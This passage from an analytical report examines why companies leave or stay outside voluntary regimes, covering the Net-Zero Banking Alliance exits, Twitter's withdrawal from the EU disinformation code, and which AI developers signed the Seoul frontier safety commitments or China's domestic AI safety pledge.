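Some of the removed companies had chosen to leave, but let the reporting deadline pass instead of formally withdrawing. Their exit is then publicly recorded as a failure to report, which looks worse than a withdrawal but matters little to companies under little public scrutiny.

Other companies intend to stay but lack the staff to file the required report. The person who handled it may have left, or the reminder may have gone to an old address. Such companies should be more common among small firms and among those that file late or rejoin soon after removal.

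Many of the removed companies probably never made a clear decision to leave. Membership is worth a little to them, but not enough to justify spending a few hours on the questionnaire, so they miss the deadline. This explanation fits the evidence best. It accounts for the higher exit rate of small firms, for which the report is a larger burden, and for the lower rate where a local network makes membership more useful. It also fits the lower rate among listed companies, whose investors sometimes check. A shortage of staff would explain why small firms leave more often, but not why early joiners stay longer.

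None of the three explanations implies that the company has behaved badly. The Compact doesn't verify the reports, so a large company with a poor record can stay for decades if it has competent staff to write them, while a well-run small business that can't spare the time is removed. Removing inactive members makes the list a better sign of good conduct only if they behave worse than the rest, and none of these studies tests that. Berliner and Prakash found that American members did not improve in areas where improvement was expensive, which suggests that continued reporting is not strong evidence of good conduct either.

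The Compact could learn more about motives from its own records of which companies filed late, wrote to withdraw, stopped paying their contributions or came back. A company that has paid its contribution but not reported has probably been careless, since it has already met the larger burden, while one that has done neither has probably lost interest. As a simple first test, the Compact could count how many of the 4,718 non-communicating participants report before the end of December, ahead of the January 2027 removal, which will show how many were only late.

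## Why do large members walk out in public?

Exits by famous companies make headlines and can prompt other members to leave, whereas hardly anyone outside a small firm notices when the Global Compact removes it for missing a report. On 6 December 2024 Goldman Sachs announced it was leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a UN-backed regime whose members promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. The other five of the six largest American banks followed within five weeks, and the alliance closed ten months after Goldman's announcement.

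Publicity makes leaving harder, because journalists ask for a reason, and campaigners and investors ask whether the company still means to keep its promises. After HSBC left the alliance in July 2025, a director of the campaign group ShareAction warned that investors would be watching for changes in the bank's policies, according to InvestorDaily's *Is political pressure driving major banks to abandon net zero coalitions*. But a public exit can also win approval that a quiet one can't. Legal Newsline's *Wells Fargo exits climate alliance after Texas review* reports that the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, called the bank's departure "great news for Texas" and said it had left at his request.

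A company that stops complying but stays on the list saves the cost of good conduct (C in the participation condition), but this doesn't help if being listed has become a liability. Most of the American banks instead left the list and said they would keep their climate targets. Leaving reduced E, the legal and political risk of membership, but only because hostile officials noticed.

### How one exit leads to another

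In the earlier example of an exit cascade, poor performers drove good members out. A cascade can also start when nobody has behaved badly, if a regime is worth more to each member when many others belong.

Suppose ten companies, A to J, belong to a regime. Each gains 10 for every member, itself included, so membership is worth 100 to each while all ten belong. The cost of staying varies by company.

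| Member | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of staying | 40 | 40 | 90 | 85 | 65 | 45 | 42 | 35 | 25 | 15 |

Every member's cost is below 100, so they all stay. Then a hostile government threatens A and B, the two members that do business in its territory, with a penalty worth 70 a year to each, which raises their costs to 110.

| Round | Members at the start | Benefit to each | Who leaves | Cost to those who leave |
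|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | A and B | 110 each |
| 2 | 8 | 80 | C and D | 90 and 85 |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | E | 65 |
| 4 | 5 | 50 | Nobody | – |

C, D and E leave although the government never threatened them. The departures stop when half the members, five, are left, because the most expensive remaining membership, F's, costs 45 and is worth 50. A slightly higher cost for F would have ended the regime. At 55, F would have left too, which would have cut the benefit to 40 and pushed out G, then H, I and J.

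That difference also determines whether the regime can recover. If the government drops its threat while five members remain, A and B gain by returning, and E, D and C then follow in turn. Once every member has left, no company gains by returning first, because a lone member receives only 10 and even J's cost is 15.

The example assumes that companies react only to exits that have already happened. If C, D and E expect A and B to leave, they may all leave at the same time, and it would then be hard to tell which exits caused the others.

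### The banks leave, country by country

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance started in 2021 with 43 banks. By October 2024 it had 144, with combined assets of $74 trillion, or 41 percent of the world's banking assets, according to IEEFA, an energy research institute. Its members had to set targets for 2030 as well as 2050.

| Date | Country | Departures |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | United States | Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America |
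| 2 and 7 January 2025 | United States | Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan Chase |
| 17 to 31 January | Canada | The six largest banks |
| February | Australia | Macquarie |
| From 4 March | Japan | Sumitomo Mitsui, Nomura, Mitsubishi UFJ, Mizuho and one other |
| 15 April | Netherlands | Triodos |
| July | United Kingdom | HSBC |
| August | United Kingdom, Switzerland | Barclays, UBS |

The American dates come from ESG Dive and BusinessWorld's *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates*. Four Canadian banks announced their exits on the same Friday (Insurance Journal, *Four Canadian Banks Quit Climate Group*, 2025). Royal Bank of Canada was the last of the six Canadian banks to leave (Bloomberg Law, *RBC Quits Climate Group as Canadian Banks Follow Wall Street*, 2025). Five of the six Japanese members also left, according to ClimaTalk's *Dropouts*.

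The alliance's membership shrank much less than the headlines suggested. It had 126 banks in August 2025, according to *Barclays joins Wall Street led exodus from net zero alliance*, 18 fewer than at its peak. At least 20 banks had left before Barclays, so a few must have joined, unless the alliance's website was out of date. But the banks that left were very large. The twelve American and Canadian banks made up a twelfth of the membership in October 2024, and the departures of December and January removed 22 percent of the members' assets, according to ABN AMRO's *What does the NZBA exodus tell us about banks' climate ambitions*.

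On 27 August the alliance's steering group asked members to vote on ending membership and turning its guidance into a framework that any bank could use, according to UNEP FI (2025), the UN environment programme's finance arm. Insurance Journal (2025) reported on 3 October that the members had agreed and the alliance had ceased operations immediately. More than 100 banks therefore left the regime together without having to announce a resignation.

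The equivalent alliance for asset managers closed even faster. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, told clients in a letter of 9 January 2025 that membership had caused confusion about its practices and exposed it to legal inquiries. According to ESG Dive, the initiative suspended its work four days later, with 325 managers still signed up. A sponsor may give up on an initiative after losing its most important member, even if many others remain.

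### What drove the American banks out?

None of the American banks gave an explicit reason for leaving, but Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton gave one on their behalf. In October 2023 he had begun to review whether members of the alliance were boycotting the oil and gas industry, because a Texas law forbids public bodies to sign contracts with companies that do. BNN Bloomberg's *Wall Street Banks Cleared by Texas AG After Leaving NZBA* (2025) explains that the banks stood to lose their part in Texas municipal-bond deals. Paxton's office closed its reviews of Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan after they left. Market access (M) leads security companies to join ICoCA, because clients in Iraq require membership. For the banks it was a reason to leave, because a government client was threatening to refuse members.

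Eighteen state attorneys general were separately investigating whether the six banks had broken consumer protection law or antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict trade, by adopting net-zero policies and restricting finance. They ended the inquiry only for Wells Fargo, according to the Arkansas Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Griffin Announces End of Investigation*. Wells Fargo had dropped its climate targets as well as its membership, while the other five banks had only left the alliance. Leaving thus removed the threat to their Texas business but did not end the antitrust inquiry, and antitrust risk alone is unlikely to explain why they left.

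The timing suggests the November 2024 election mattered too. The banks had stayed for 14 months after Paxton opened his review, then left within nine weeks of Donald Trump's victory. Trump's return made state investigations more likely to receive federal support. But an election can't explain every such exit. In 2023, when Joe Biden was president, half the members of the insurers' net-zero alliance left, and the reinsurer Munich Re cited "material antitrust risks", according to NTD's *As Banks Quit UN Climate Alliance*.

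The alliance had also made its rules more demanding. In April 2024 it extended the commitment from lending to underwriting, which means arranging share and bond sales for companies (ESG Today, *Net Zero Banking Alliance Ceases Operations*, 2025). Underwriting is a core business of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, so the change may have raised their costs more than an ordinary lender's. But both banks said they would keep their climate goals, and if they did, leaving saved them little.

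The targets had also cost members little so far. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Banks and Asset Managers Abandon the Goal of Net Zero* summarises a large study of members' lending, which found that members neither withdrew from polluting industries nor lent more for renewable power. If C was low, a bank would save little by leaving.

The benefits may have been low too. An article republished by Changemakr Asia, based on interviews with more than 80 executives and campaigners, argues that the alliances never made much business sense and that the banks needed little pushing. This mostly complements the political explanation, since a modest threat is enough to drive out a company that gains almost nothing from staying.

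### What share prices reveal

No study cleanly separates antitrust risk, politics and the cost of the targets. Hartanto and colleagues come closest, having measured how the shares of 102 listed banks moved when members announced their exits between December 2024 and August 2025. On average, the leavers' shares did not move by more than chance would explain. American leavers tended to do better than others, which fits the idea that they had escaped political pressure. The differences between banks were consistent with two motives, cutting costs and avoiding political and legal risk, but the second combines antitrust with politics.

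In *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance* (2026), Yildirim and Vanwalleghem also found no significant effect on leavers. They looked at joining as well. The founding members' shares fell by about 2 percent when they signed in 2021, while later signings had no significant effect. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem infer that investors at first expected the promises to be kept and to cost money, and later stopped believing in them. If so, leaving in 2025 released the banks from a burden that investors had already discounted, and the cost of the targets is a weak explanation for the walkouts. (Another possibility is that investors had expected the exits, in which case the shares would have moved before the announcements.)

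Hartanto and colleagues also found that the shares of banks that stayed in the alliance fell on several exit dates, which is directly relevant to exit cascades. They conclude that investors thought staying reduced a bank's value once the alliance was losing credibility.

### A cascade or a shared threat?

Barclays gave the clearest account of a cascade by any member. Cyprus Mail's *Barclays ditches climate alliance as key members pull out* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the bank said that, with most global banks gone, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition". More than 100 other members remained, but Barclays counted only the global banks. In the worked example every member adds 10 to the value of membership, but in a real regime a large bank such as JPMorgan may add far more than a small local lender.

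Banks responding separately to the same threat could have produced the same sequence. Paxton's review had covered Barclays too, and a bank may prefer to blame other members' exits rather than admit to political pressure. When Sumitomo Mitsui left, The Japan Times (2025) pointed to pressure on lenders operating in the United States and a wish for more freedom over targets. Nomura spoke of adapting to "evolving rules" in different regions, according to The Japan Times. If this explanation is right, banks with more American business would leave earlier, whether or not other members had left.

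HSBC and Macquarie gave a third reason, saying that the alliance had helped them build their climate plans and that they no longer needed it. This is plausible, because a company that joins to learn has less reason to stay once it has learned, but it doesn't explain why both banks finished learning just after the American banks left.

The evidence suggests that American politics and the early exits themselves both led banks to leave. American politics explains which banks left first and when. Those exits then probably made staying less valuable for the others, judging by the fall in remaining members' share prices and Barclays's statement. Comparing banks with similar American business but different ties to the departed members could show how much each cause contributed.

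The dispute continued after the banks left. *Making sense of the latest GOP attack on corporate climate action* (Giles, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Republican attorneys general had shifted their attention to the four largest accounting firms. A month later, Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026) reported that leading banks were weakening their net-zero commitments and in some cases withdrawing them. Not every bank, therefore, kept its promise to maintain its targets after leaving, and there was no longer an alliance to receive complaints.

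### Twitter leaves a code that was becoming law

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018 as a set of voluntary promises by online platforms. Twitter signed a stricter version in June 2022, four months before Elon Musk bought the company. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was tying the code to the Digital Services Act, a law that obliges very large platforms to reduce risks such as disinformation. A platform that follows a recognised code can use that as evidence that it complies with the law.

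In February 2023 the Commission criticised Twitter's first report under the new code for its lack of data. On 26 May Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, announced that Twitter had left the code. He added that it would still have to fight disinformation, because the law would apply to it from 25 August.

Twitter gave no public explanation for leaving. Musk had dismissed more than half the staff, so the company may have lacked the people to write the reports. He also presented himself as an opponent of censorship, and part of his audience saw such codes as censorship. The motive may also have been legal, since a regulator would soon be able to judge the company by its promises under the code. The poor February report fits a lack of staff or interest, but the timing of the exit fits the legal explanation at least as well.

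Twitter's exit did not lead to a series of others. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were still signatories when the code became a formal part of the law's enforcement in July 2025. Their main benefit from membership was an easier relationship with the regulator (G), and the value of that to Google does not depend on whether Twitter belongs. Members could also drop individual promises without leaving. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not take on the code's fact-checking commitments.

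After leaving the code, Twitter no longer had to file the code's reports, but it still had to obey the law. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million over its paid "verified" badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The code also covers the last two. American officials condemned the fine as an attack on an American company, so X still had political sympathy. In January 2026 the Commission opened another investigation, into X's use of the chatbot Grok.

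### Baidu lets a membership expire

Baidu, the Chinese search company, left the Partnership on AI much more quietly. American technology companies founded the partnership in 2016 as a non-profit forum on the responsible use of AI, and Baidu became its first Chinese member in October 2018. In June 2020, Wired reported that Baidu had not renewed its membership. The reason given was the cost of membership at a time of financial pressure. Baidu said it still shared the partnership's aims and was discussing renewal.

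Baidu's revenue fell 7 percent in the first quarter of 2020 but was still about $3 billion, so a non-profit's dues can't have been a serious burden. But membership may not have been worth the dues. The United States had put several Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist in October 2019, and a place in an American-led forum was becoming less useful to a Chinese company and perhaps awkward at home. No public evidence shows whether Baidu left over money or politics.

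Baidu was still willing to make voluntary promises after it left the partnership. In December 2024 it signed a set of AI safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry association. A company may change the audience it wants to impress without changing its views on safety. Because Baidu was the partnership's only Chinese member, its departure also gave the American members little reason to reconsider their own membership.

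### Does loosening the rules keep members?

The banking alliance tried to stop members from leaving by loosening its requirements. In April 2025 its members voted to turn requirements, including the 2030 targets, into recommendations. They also replaced the goal of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees with "well below 2 degrees, striving for 1.5 degrees", according to Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*. The chair said 90 percent of members supported the changes and hoped the new terms would attract more banks.

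Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending, left on the day of the announcement because the rules had become too weak. Its chief economist, Stegeman (2025), later contrasted this in *Netherlands* with the exits of HSBC and Barclays, which he took as proof that voluntary promises collapse once they threaten profits. Impact Investor's *FD* (2025) reported that the three larger Dutch members, Rabobank, ABN AMRO and ING, stayed. Other exits slowed for about three months, then resumed with HSBC.

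Loosening the rules helps only when it lowers costs by a larger proportion than it lowers the value of the name. In the worked example, suppose A and B have left, and the sponsor relaxes the standard so that every remaining member's costs fall by 20 percent. C's cost drops from 90 to 72 and D's from 85 to 68. If the name loses only 5 percent of its value, membership is worth 76 to each of the eight, and nobody else leaves. If the name loses 30 percent of its value, membership is worth only 56, so C and D leave anyway. E follows, which reduces the benefit to 35. That is below F's cost of 36, so F leaves too, and then G, H, I and J. Without the change, five members would have stayed.

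The alliance's history somewhat favours the pessimistic case but doesn't prove it. The new rules may have helped make the months after April quieter, or the banks most exposed to American politics may simply have already left. Nobody knows whether HSBC would have left sooner under the old rules. The same UN body's broader Responsible Banking community, whose members make less specific climate promises, had more than 350 banks at the end of 2025, according to UNEP FI's *2025 in review*. Undemanding regimes can evidently hold many members, though that one had not drawn the same political attack.

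Loosening the targets at any time after the election would probably have been too late for the American banks. Paxton objected to their belonging to the alliance at all, and the only rule change that could have resolved his objection was abolishing membership, which members did in October.

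## Which AI developers signed the Seoul commitments, and why did others stay outside?

No company can formally resign from the Seoul commitments, so the best evidence of how much AI developers valued them is which companies signed and which could have signed but did not.

### What the signatories promised

The text that the UK government published has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four contain the main promises. For its frontier models, each company will:

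1. assess the risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close a model is to them;
3. explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds;
4. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, which "in the extreme" means not developing or deploying the model at all.

The companies also promised to keep improving these methods, to assign staff and money to them, to report publicly on progress and to explain how outsiders help judge the risks. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

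The companies kept a good deal of freedom. Each sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", but must explain how it chose them. It can change its approach if it publishes its reasons, and it can withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm of disclosure would outweigh the benefit to society.

The promises also cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company well behind the leaders can therefore sign without changing its conduct, and its main cost is writing the framework. The cost could be much higher for a leader. If a leading developer sees a 1 percent chance that its thresholds will one day stop it from releasing a $5 billion product it would otherwise have released, the promise has an expected cost of $50 million. The developer can reduce that cost by setting its thresholds high.

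### Twenty names

| Country | Signed on 21 May 2024 | Added on 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | – |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | – |
| Canada | Cohere | – |
| France | Mistral AI | – |

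The list has not grown since. In June 2026 the UK government still gave 7 February 2025 as the date of the list's last update. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a report on AI safety governance from a Chinese state think tank, also counted 20 signatories in September 2025.

The signatories have little in common besides working on AI. The Technology Innovation Institute is a state research body in Abu Dhabi that releases its language models for free, and NVIDIA mainly designs chips. Magic is a Californian start-up that hopes to reach human-level AI by automating research and coding, according to MLex (2025). The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* described the original sixteen as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". That description fit Google better than Inflection AI, especially as Microsoft had hired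 away most of Inflection's staff two months earlier.

Both sets of names appeared just before summits that drew the world's press. Companies were due to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, and officials added the last four names on the Friday before it. The UK technology ministry did not respond to MLex's request for comment, so it isn't clear whether the four had applied or the hosts had approached them. A company that signs a one-time pledge gets most of its publicity when the pledge is announced, which may help explain why no company has joined at other times.

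China remains underrepresented among the signatories relative to its share of notable AI models. One of the original sixteen was Chinese, and three of the current twenty are. China produced 24.2 percent of the notable models of 2024, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as cited by China Daily.

### Who was at the summit?

The hosts largely decided which companies had a chance to sign. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, they used the same invitation list as for the Bletchley Park summit six months earlier. The UK government's list of participants names 17 companies, of which 14 signed. The exceptions were Tencent, LG AI Research and SK Telecom. Only Inflection AI and Zhipu.ai signed without appearing on the list.

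Taking part in the summit therefore correlated with signing more closely than any other company characteristic did. The correlation doesn't show that attending persuaded companies to sign, because officials must have negotiated the text beforehand and may have given places to companies that had already agreed to it.

A milder pledge followed the next day. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024) reports that 14 companies adopted the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which covered diversity and inclusion, watermarks on AI-generated content and the sharing of good safety practice. Eight had also signed the frontier commitments. The other six were LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT, Kakao, Adobe and Salesforce. These six were willing to make public promises about AI, but they may not have wanted to promise to set risk thresholds, regarded their models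 as frontier models, or been invited to sign.

### Nine developers that did not sign

Many companies that had their own AI models in May 2024 are still not on the Seoul list. The nine below include the best-known Chinese developers, Apple, and the two South Korean companies that attended the summit without signing.

| Developer | Evidence that the hosts approached it | Public refusal or stated reason | Other AI pledge |
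|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | It took part in the summit | None | Chinese industry commitments |
| Alibaba | It took part in the Bletchley summit, and organisers approached unnamed Chinese companies before Seoul | None | Chinese industry commitments |
| Baidu | Organisers approached unnamed Chinese companies | None | Chinese industry commitments |
| ByteDance | The same | None | Chinese industry commitments, through its cloud unit |
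| DeepSeek | The same | None | Chinese industry commitments |
| Moonshot AI | The same | None | Not among the first signatories of the Chinese commitments |
| Apple | None | None | A White House pledge, July 2024 |
| LG AI Research | It took part in the summit | None | Seoul AI Business Pledge |
| SK Telecom | It took part in the summit | None | Seoul AI Business Pledge |

None of the nine is known to have publicly refused to sign or given a reason for not signing. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the creators of the commitments contacted Chinese companies before the summit, but it doesn't name the companies. It adds that lack of interest was not necessarily the reason they stayed out.

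Tencent, LG AI Research and SK Telecom come closest to having declined, because they were at the summit and presumably knew about the text. Alibaba had been at Bletchley, so it was probably invited to Seoul, but it does not appear among the participants. DeepSeek was still little known outside China in May 2024, and officials may not have thought of it. Apple's absence from the signatories is the hardest to explain, because it accepted a White House pledge on AI safety two months later and so had no general objection to such promises.

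MiniMax, 01.AI, Magic and NVIDIA did not sign the commitments in May 2024 but did so nine months later, so a company's initial absence was not necessarily a permanent rejection. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, still recorded DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud business as "Not Signed".

Companies founded after the summit had fewer chances to sign. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, could have joined only in the second round. Thinking Machines Lab, another venture by former OpenAI staff, launched eleven days after officials last changed the list, and the hosts have not advertised any way to sign up since then. The absence of these companies is evidence about how the sponsors ran the regime, but almost no evidence about the companies' views on safety.

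### Do the predictions fit?

The participation condition suggests that several kinds of company would be more likely to sign. The table compares the 20 signatories with the nine developers that did not sign.

| Companies should be more likely to sign if they | Signatories (20) | Non-signatories (9) | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already have a safety policy (low C) | At least 4: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Magic | None known | Yes, but it covers few companies |
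| Have business customers abroad (M) | Most, including Amazon, Cohere and IBM | At least 4: Alibaba, Apple, ByteDance, Tencent | Poorly |
| Come from a country whose leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration (G) | 15 | 3: Apple, LG AI Research, SK Telecom | Best of the five |
| Expect new regulation (G) | Nearly all | Nearly all | Impossible to tell |
| Are newcomers seeking recognition (R) | 10 founded in 2019 or later | 2: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | Somewhat |

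Some signatories already had safety policies when they joined. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, Google followed four days before the Seoul summit, and Magic had one before it signed. For these companies, signing mostly meant promising to continue what they had already announced, and OpenAI's head of global affairs cited the company's own policy when she welcomed the commitments. The Seoul text resembles these policies, so the hosts may have based it on what the leading companies were already doing. But most signatories joined without such a policy, perhaps because they had nine months to write one or didn't expect their models to reach the frontier. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, contains frameworks from 12 companies, all signatories. The list may overstate the link between having a policy and signing, because METR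 compiled it to follow up the Seoul commitments and might not have included an outsider's policy.

Access to buyers explains much of ICoCA's recent growth but little about which AI developers signed at Seoul. Alibaba and Tencent sell cloud computing abroad, ByteDance sells advertising on TikTok, and Apple sells to businesses almost everywhere, yet none of them signed. The Technology Innovation Institute, which has few customers of any kind, did. The difference from ICoCA may be that no large buyer is known to have required its AI suppliers to sign the Seoul commitments.

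A company whose government is helping to host or promote a pledge gains goodwill at home by signing, and may embarrass officials by refusing. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders representing ten countries and the European Union agreed the declaration at the summit. The countries included the United States, South Korea, Canada and France. Three-quarters of the companies that signed the commitments are headquartered in those four countries, compared with a third of the companies that did not sign. The two signatories from the United Arab Emirates fit this explanation more loosely. Their government has close ties to both companies and took part in the summit, but it did not join the declaration.

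**Expected regulation.** EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act on the day the Seoul summit opened. The law covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, so most large developers could expect new rules whether or not they signed the commitments. Chinese developers already had to register their algorithms and undergo safety assessments at home. The signatories' public statements don't suggest that they hoped to prevent a law. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments helped "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation", and IBM's privacy chief spoke in favour of effective regulation. But a company hoping to forestall a law would be unlikely to say so in a government press release.

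Signing put a company beside Google and OpenAI, and that recognition was worth more to young companies than to Apple. Half the signatories were about five years old or younger at the first summit where they could have signed. G42's chief technology officer said the company was "proud to join this coalition". The pattern also appears within China, where all the companies have the same government. Three of the five start-ups signed (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, but not DeepSeek or Moonshot AI), but none of the four large companies did. With so few companies, this could easily be luck. If three of the nine had signed at random, all three would have been start-ups about 12 percent of the time.

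### How much can twenty cases show?

Even the link between signing and a company's home government depends on which companies are in the comparison group. If 20 of the 29 companies had signed at random, there would have been about a 4 percent chance that at least 15 of the signatories came from countries in the declaration. That looks like fairly good evidence that a company's home country mattered.

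Adobe, Salesforce, KT and Kakao, the other four companies that signed only the milder business pledge, are all American or South Korean and had their own AI models. Including them raises the share of non-signatories from countries in the declaration from 3 of 9 to 7 of 13. This weakens the pattern, and one at least as strong would occur by chance about 19 percent of the time. There is no agreed list of the developers that ought to have signed in May 2024, so neither figure is definitive.

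These calculations also wrongly treat the companies' decisions as separate. A few officials chose whom to approach, and may have started with companies they already knew. American developers tended to have several of the relevant traits at once, including foreign customers, a friendly government and earlier safety promises to the White House, so it's hard to say which trait mattered. A list from the hosts of the companies they invited and the replies they received would help more than further comparison of traits, because it would show which companies refused and which were never invited.

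### Why did most Chinese developers stay out?

Three of the nine Chinese developers considered here signed, compared with 17 of the 20 from other countries. Diplomacy probably explains some of that gap. According to CSIS, the hosts invited China to the ministers' meeting but not the leaders' session. At the end of the summit, 27 countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. A Chinese company that signed was therefore promising to set thresholds that its own government had not endorsed. Signing without asking Beijing first would also have been awkward, because the text encourages companies to consult their home governments on thresholds and to give them details that the public can't see.

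Singer also suggests an economic reason. China's government wanted AI to help revive growth and was trying to reassure technology companies after its crackdown on them earlier in the decade. Firm limits on what a company may build could have looked like a continuation of that crackdown. This is an inference from government policy, and none of the companies has confirmed it.

The rewards abroad may also have been small. In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu.ai signed, the United States put the company on its trade blacklist. Signing had evidently not protected it much from Washington. MiniMax and 01.AI nevertheless signed about three weeks later, so they must have seen some other benefit, or very little downside.

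MLex reports that Alibaba and Tencent have invested in MiniMax, and that Tencent and companies in the Alibaba group have backed Zhipu.ai. These investments also let the large companies see how the start-ups fared under the commitments before making any promise themselves.

### The Chinese industry's own commitments

Seven months after Seoul, most of the Chinese companies that had stayed out signed a similar pledge at home. On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The sponsor was the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a business association that works closely with CAICT, which belongs to China's industry ministry.

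AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) gives the text in English and the legal names of the signatories. They are better known as Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance's Volcano Engine, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI unit, DeepSeek, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Megvii, MiniMax, SenseTime, Tencent, Zhipu.ai, 01.AI and the security company 360. All three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments are among them. Several of the others, including Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii, were already on the American trade blacklist and could expect little from a regime that Western governments had launched.

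Singer concludes from the similar wording that the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese text. Under both, companies promise to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), explain what the models can and can't do, and use AI to address society's great problems. The two texts differ mainly in what happens when a model turns out to be too dangerous.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
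|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Set thresholds for severe risks and explain how the company chose them | Set "realistic" baselines for risk |
| A model that is too dangerous | Do not develop or deploy it | No specific promise |
| Testing | Look for severe and novel threats | Test before each release or update, with attention to uses such as medicine, finance and law |
| Models that anyone can download | No separate promise | Take "appropriate safety measures" |
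| Security | Protect unreleased models from theft | Protect training data, customers' data, hardware and software |
| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025 | Safety measures and the model's limitations, with no date |

A company that signed the Chinese text took on more everyday security work but did not promise to give up a model. CAICT does not seem to regard thresholds as the main point of the Seoul text either, since its report summarises it as a promise to complete specified tests before release.

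### What did joining at home offer?

The domestic pledge gave companies a better chance of influencing their own regulator. In 2019 the same alliance published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline for AI companies, which New America translated into English (*Translation*, 2019). Singer reports that this pledge and the alliance's other recommendations from 2019 and 2020 became the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expects this pattern to continue has good reason to join early, while it can still affect the wording. Good relations with CAICT also help, because it plays a central role in setting national AI standards and testing models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

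Under the participation condition, the Chinese commitments offered a larger G than Seoul, with a lower C for companies near the frontier and less political risk (E). But they may have required more paperwork (F). CAICT asked signatories to report on their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025 and, according to Concordia AI, referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies for examples of how to assess risk. In July 2025, 18 companies published a total of 43 examples of their safety work on a dedicated website. The number of signatories has since reached 22, according to CAICT.

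CAICT asks companies for reports and publishes them, which brings it closer to running a membership body than the hosts of Seoul have been. It still relies on what companies choose to disclose, and it has not announced a penalty for those that don't disclose. Because CAICT is an arm of the industry ministry, a Chinese company may also hesitate to turn down its request to sign. A signature is therefore weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it would be if the company felt free to refuse.

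The domestic pledge could have made companies either less or more willing to sign the Seoul commitments. A company that has already satisfied its own government may see no need for a foreign promise, but a Chinese version of an idea can also make the foreign version politically safer. Singer notes that China launched its own plan for global AI governance two weeks before it signed the declaration at Bletchley, and in January 2025 he hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul commitments before the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI joined 45 days after signing the domestic pledge. The other 14 companies for which that pledge was the first of its kind did not. The Seoul list has not changed since, so it isn't known whether any of them tried to join later.

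The Chinese regime has continued to develop. The alliance has organised separate commitments on AI agents, which 13 companies signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In July 2025 CAICT and several research bodies announced an expanded version of the original text. Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) shows that the new version added promises to cooperate internationally and to guard against AI misuse in high-risk fields.

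Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round. A reader replied beneath the article that companies had not yet signed the new text, and that DeepSeek had just reported on how it was carrying out the original one. The published announcement supports the reader's first point. It lists no companies as signatories and presents the framework as an initiative of the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose founding members are universities, laboratories and think tanks. CAICT said only that it would work with companies that had signed the earlier commitments to put the new ones into practice, so DeepSeek may have had nothing to sign.

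## Can an AI company abandon the Seoul commitments without leaving?

The UK government's text provides for no secretariat, dues, annual report or removal, so a company that stops keeping the Seoul commitments stays on the list. No exits have therefore been recorded, while ICoCA, the regime for security companies, has recently lost about 7 percent of its companies a year. This difference doesn't show that AI developers are happier with their regime than security companies are. If the Seoul hosts had applied the UN Global Compact's five-month rule for removing companies to the safety frameworks due in February 2025, they would have removed eight of the twenty signatories by that July.

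### Who published a safety framework?

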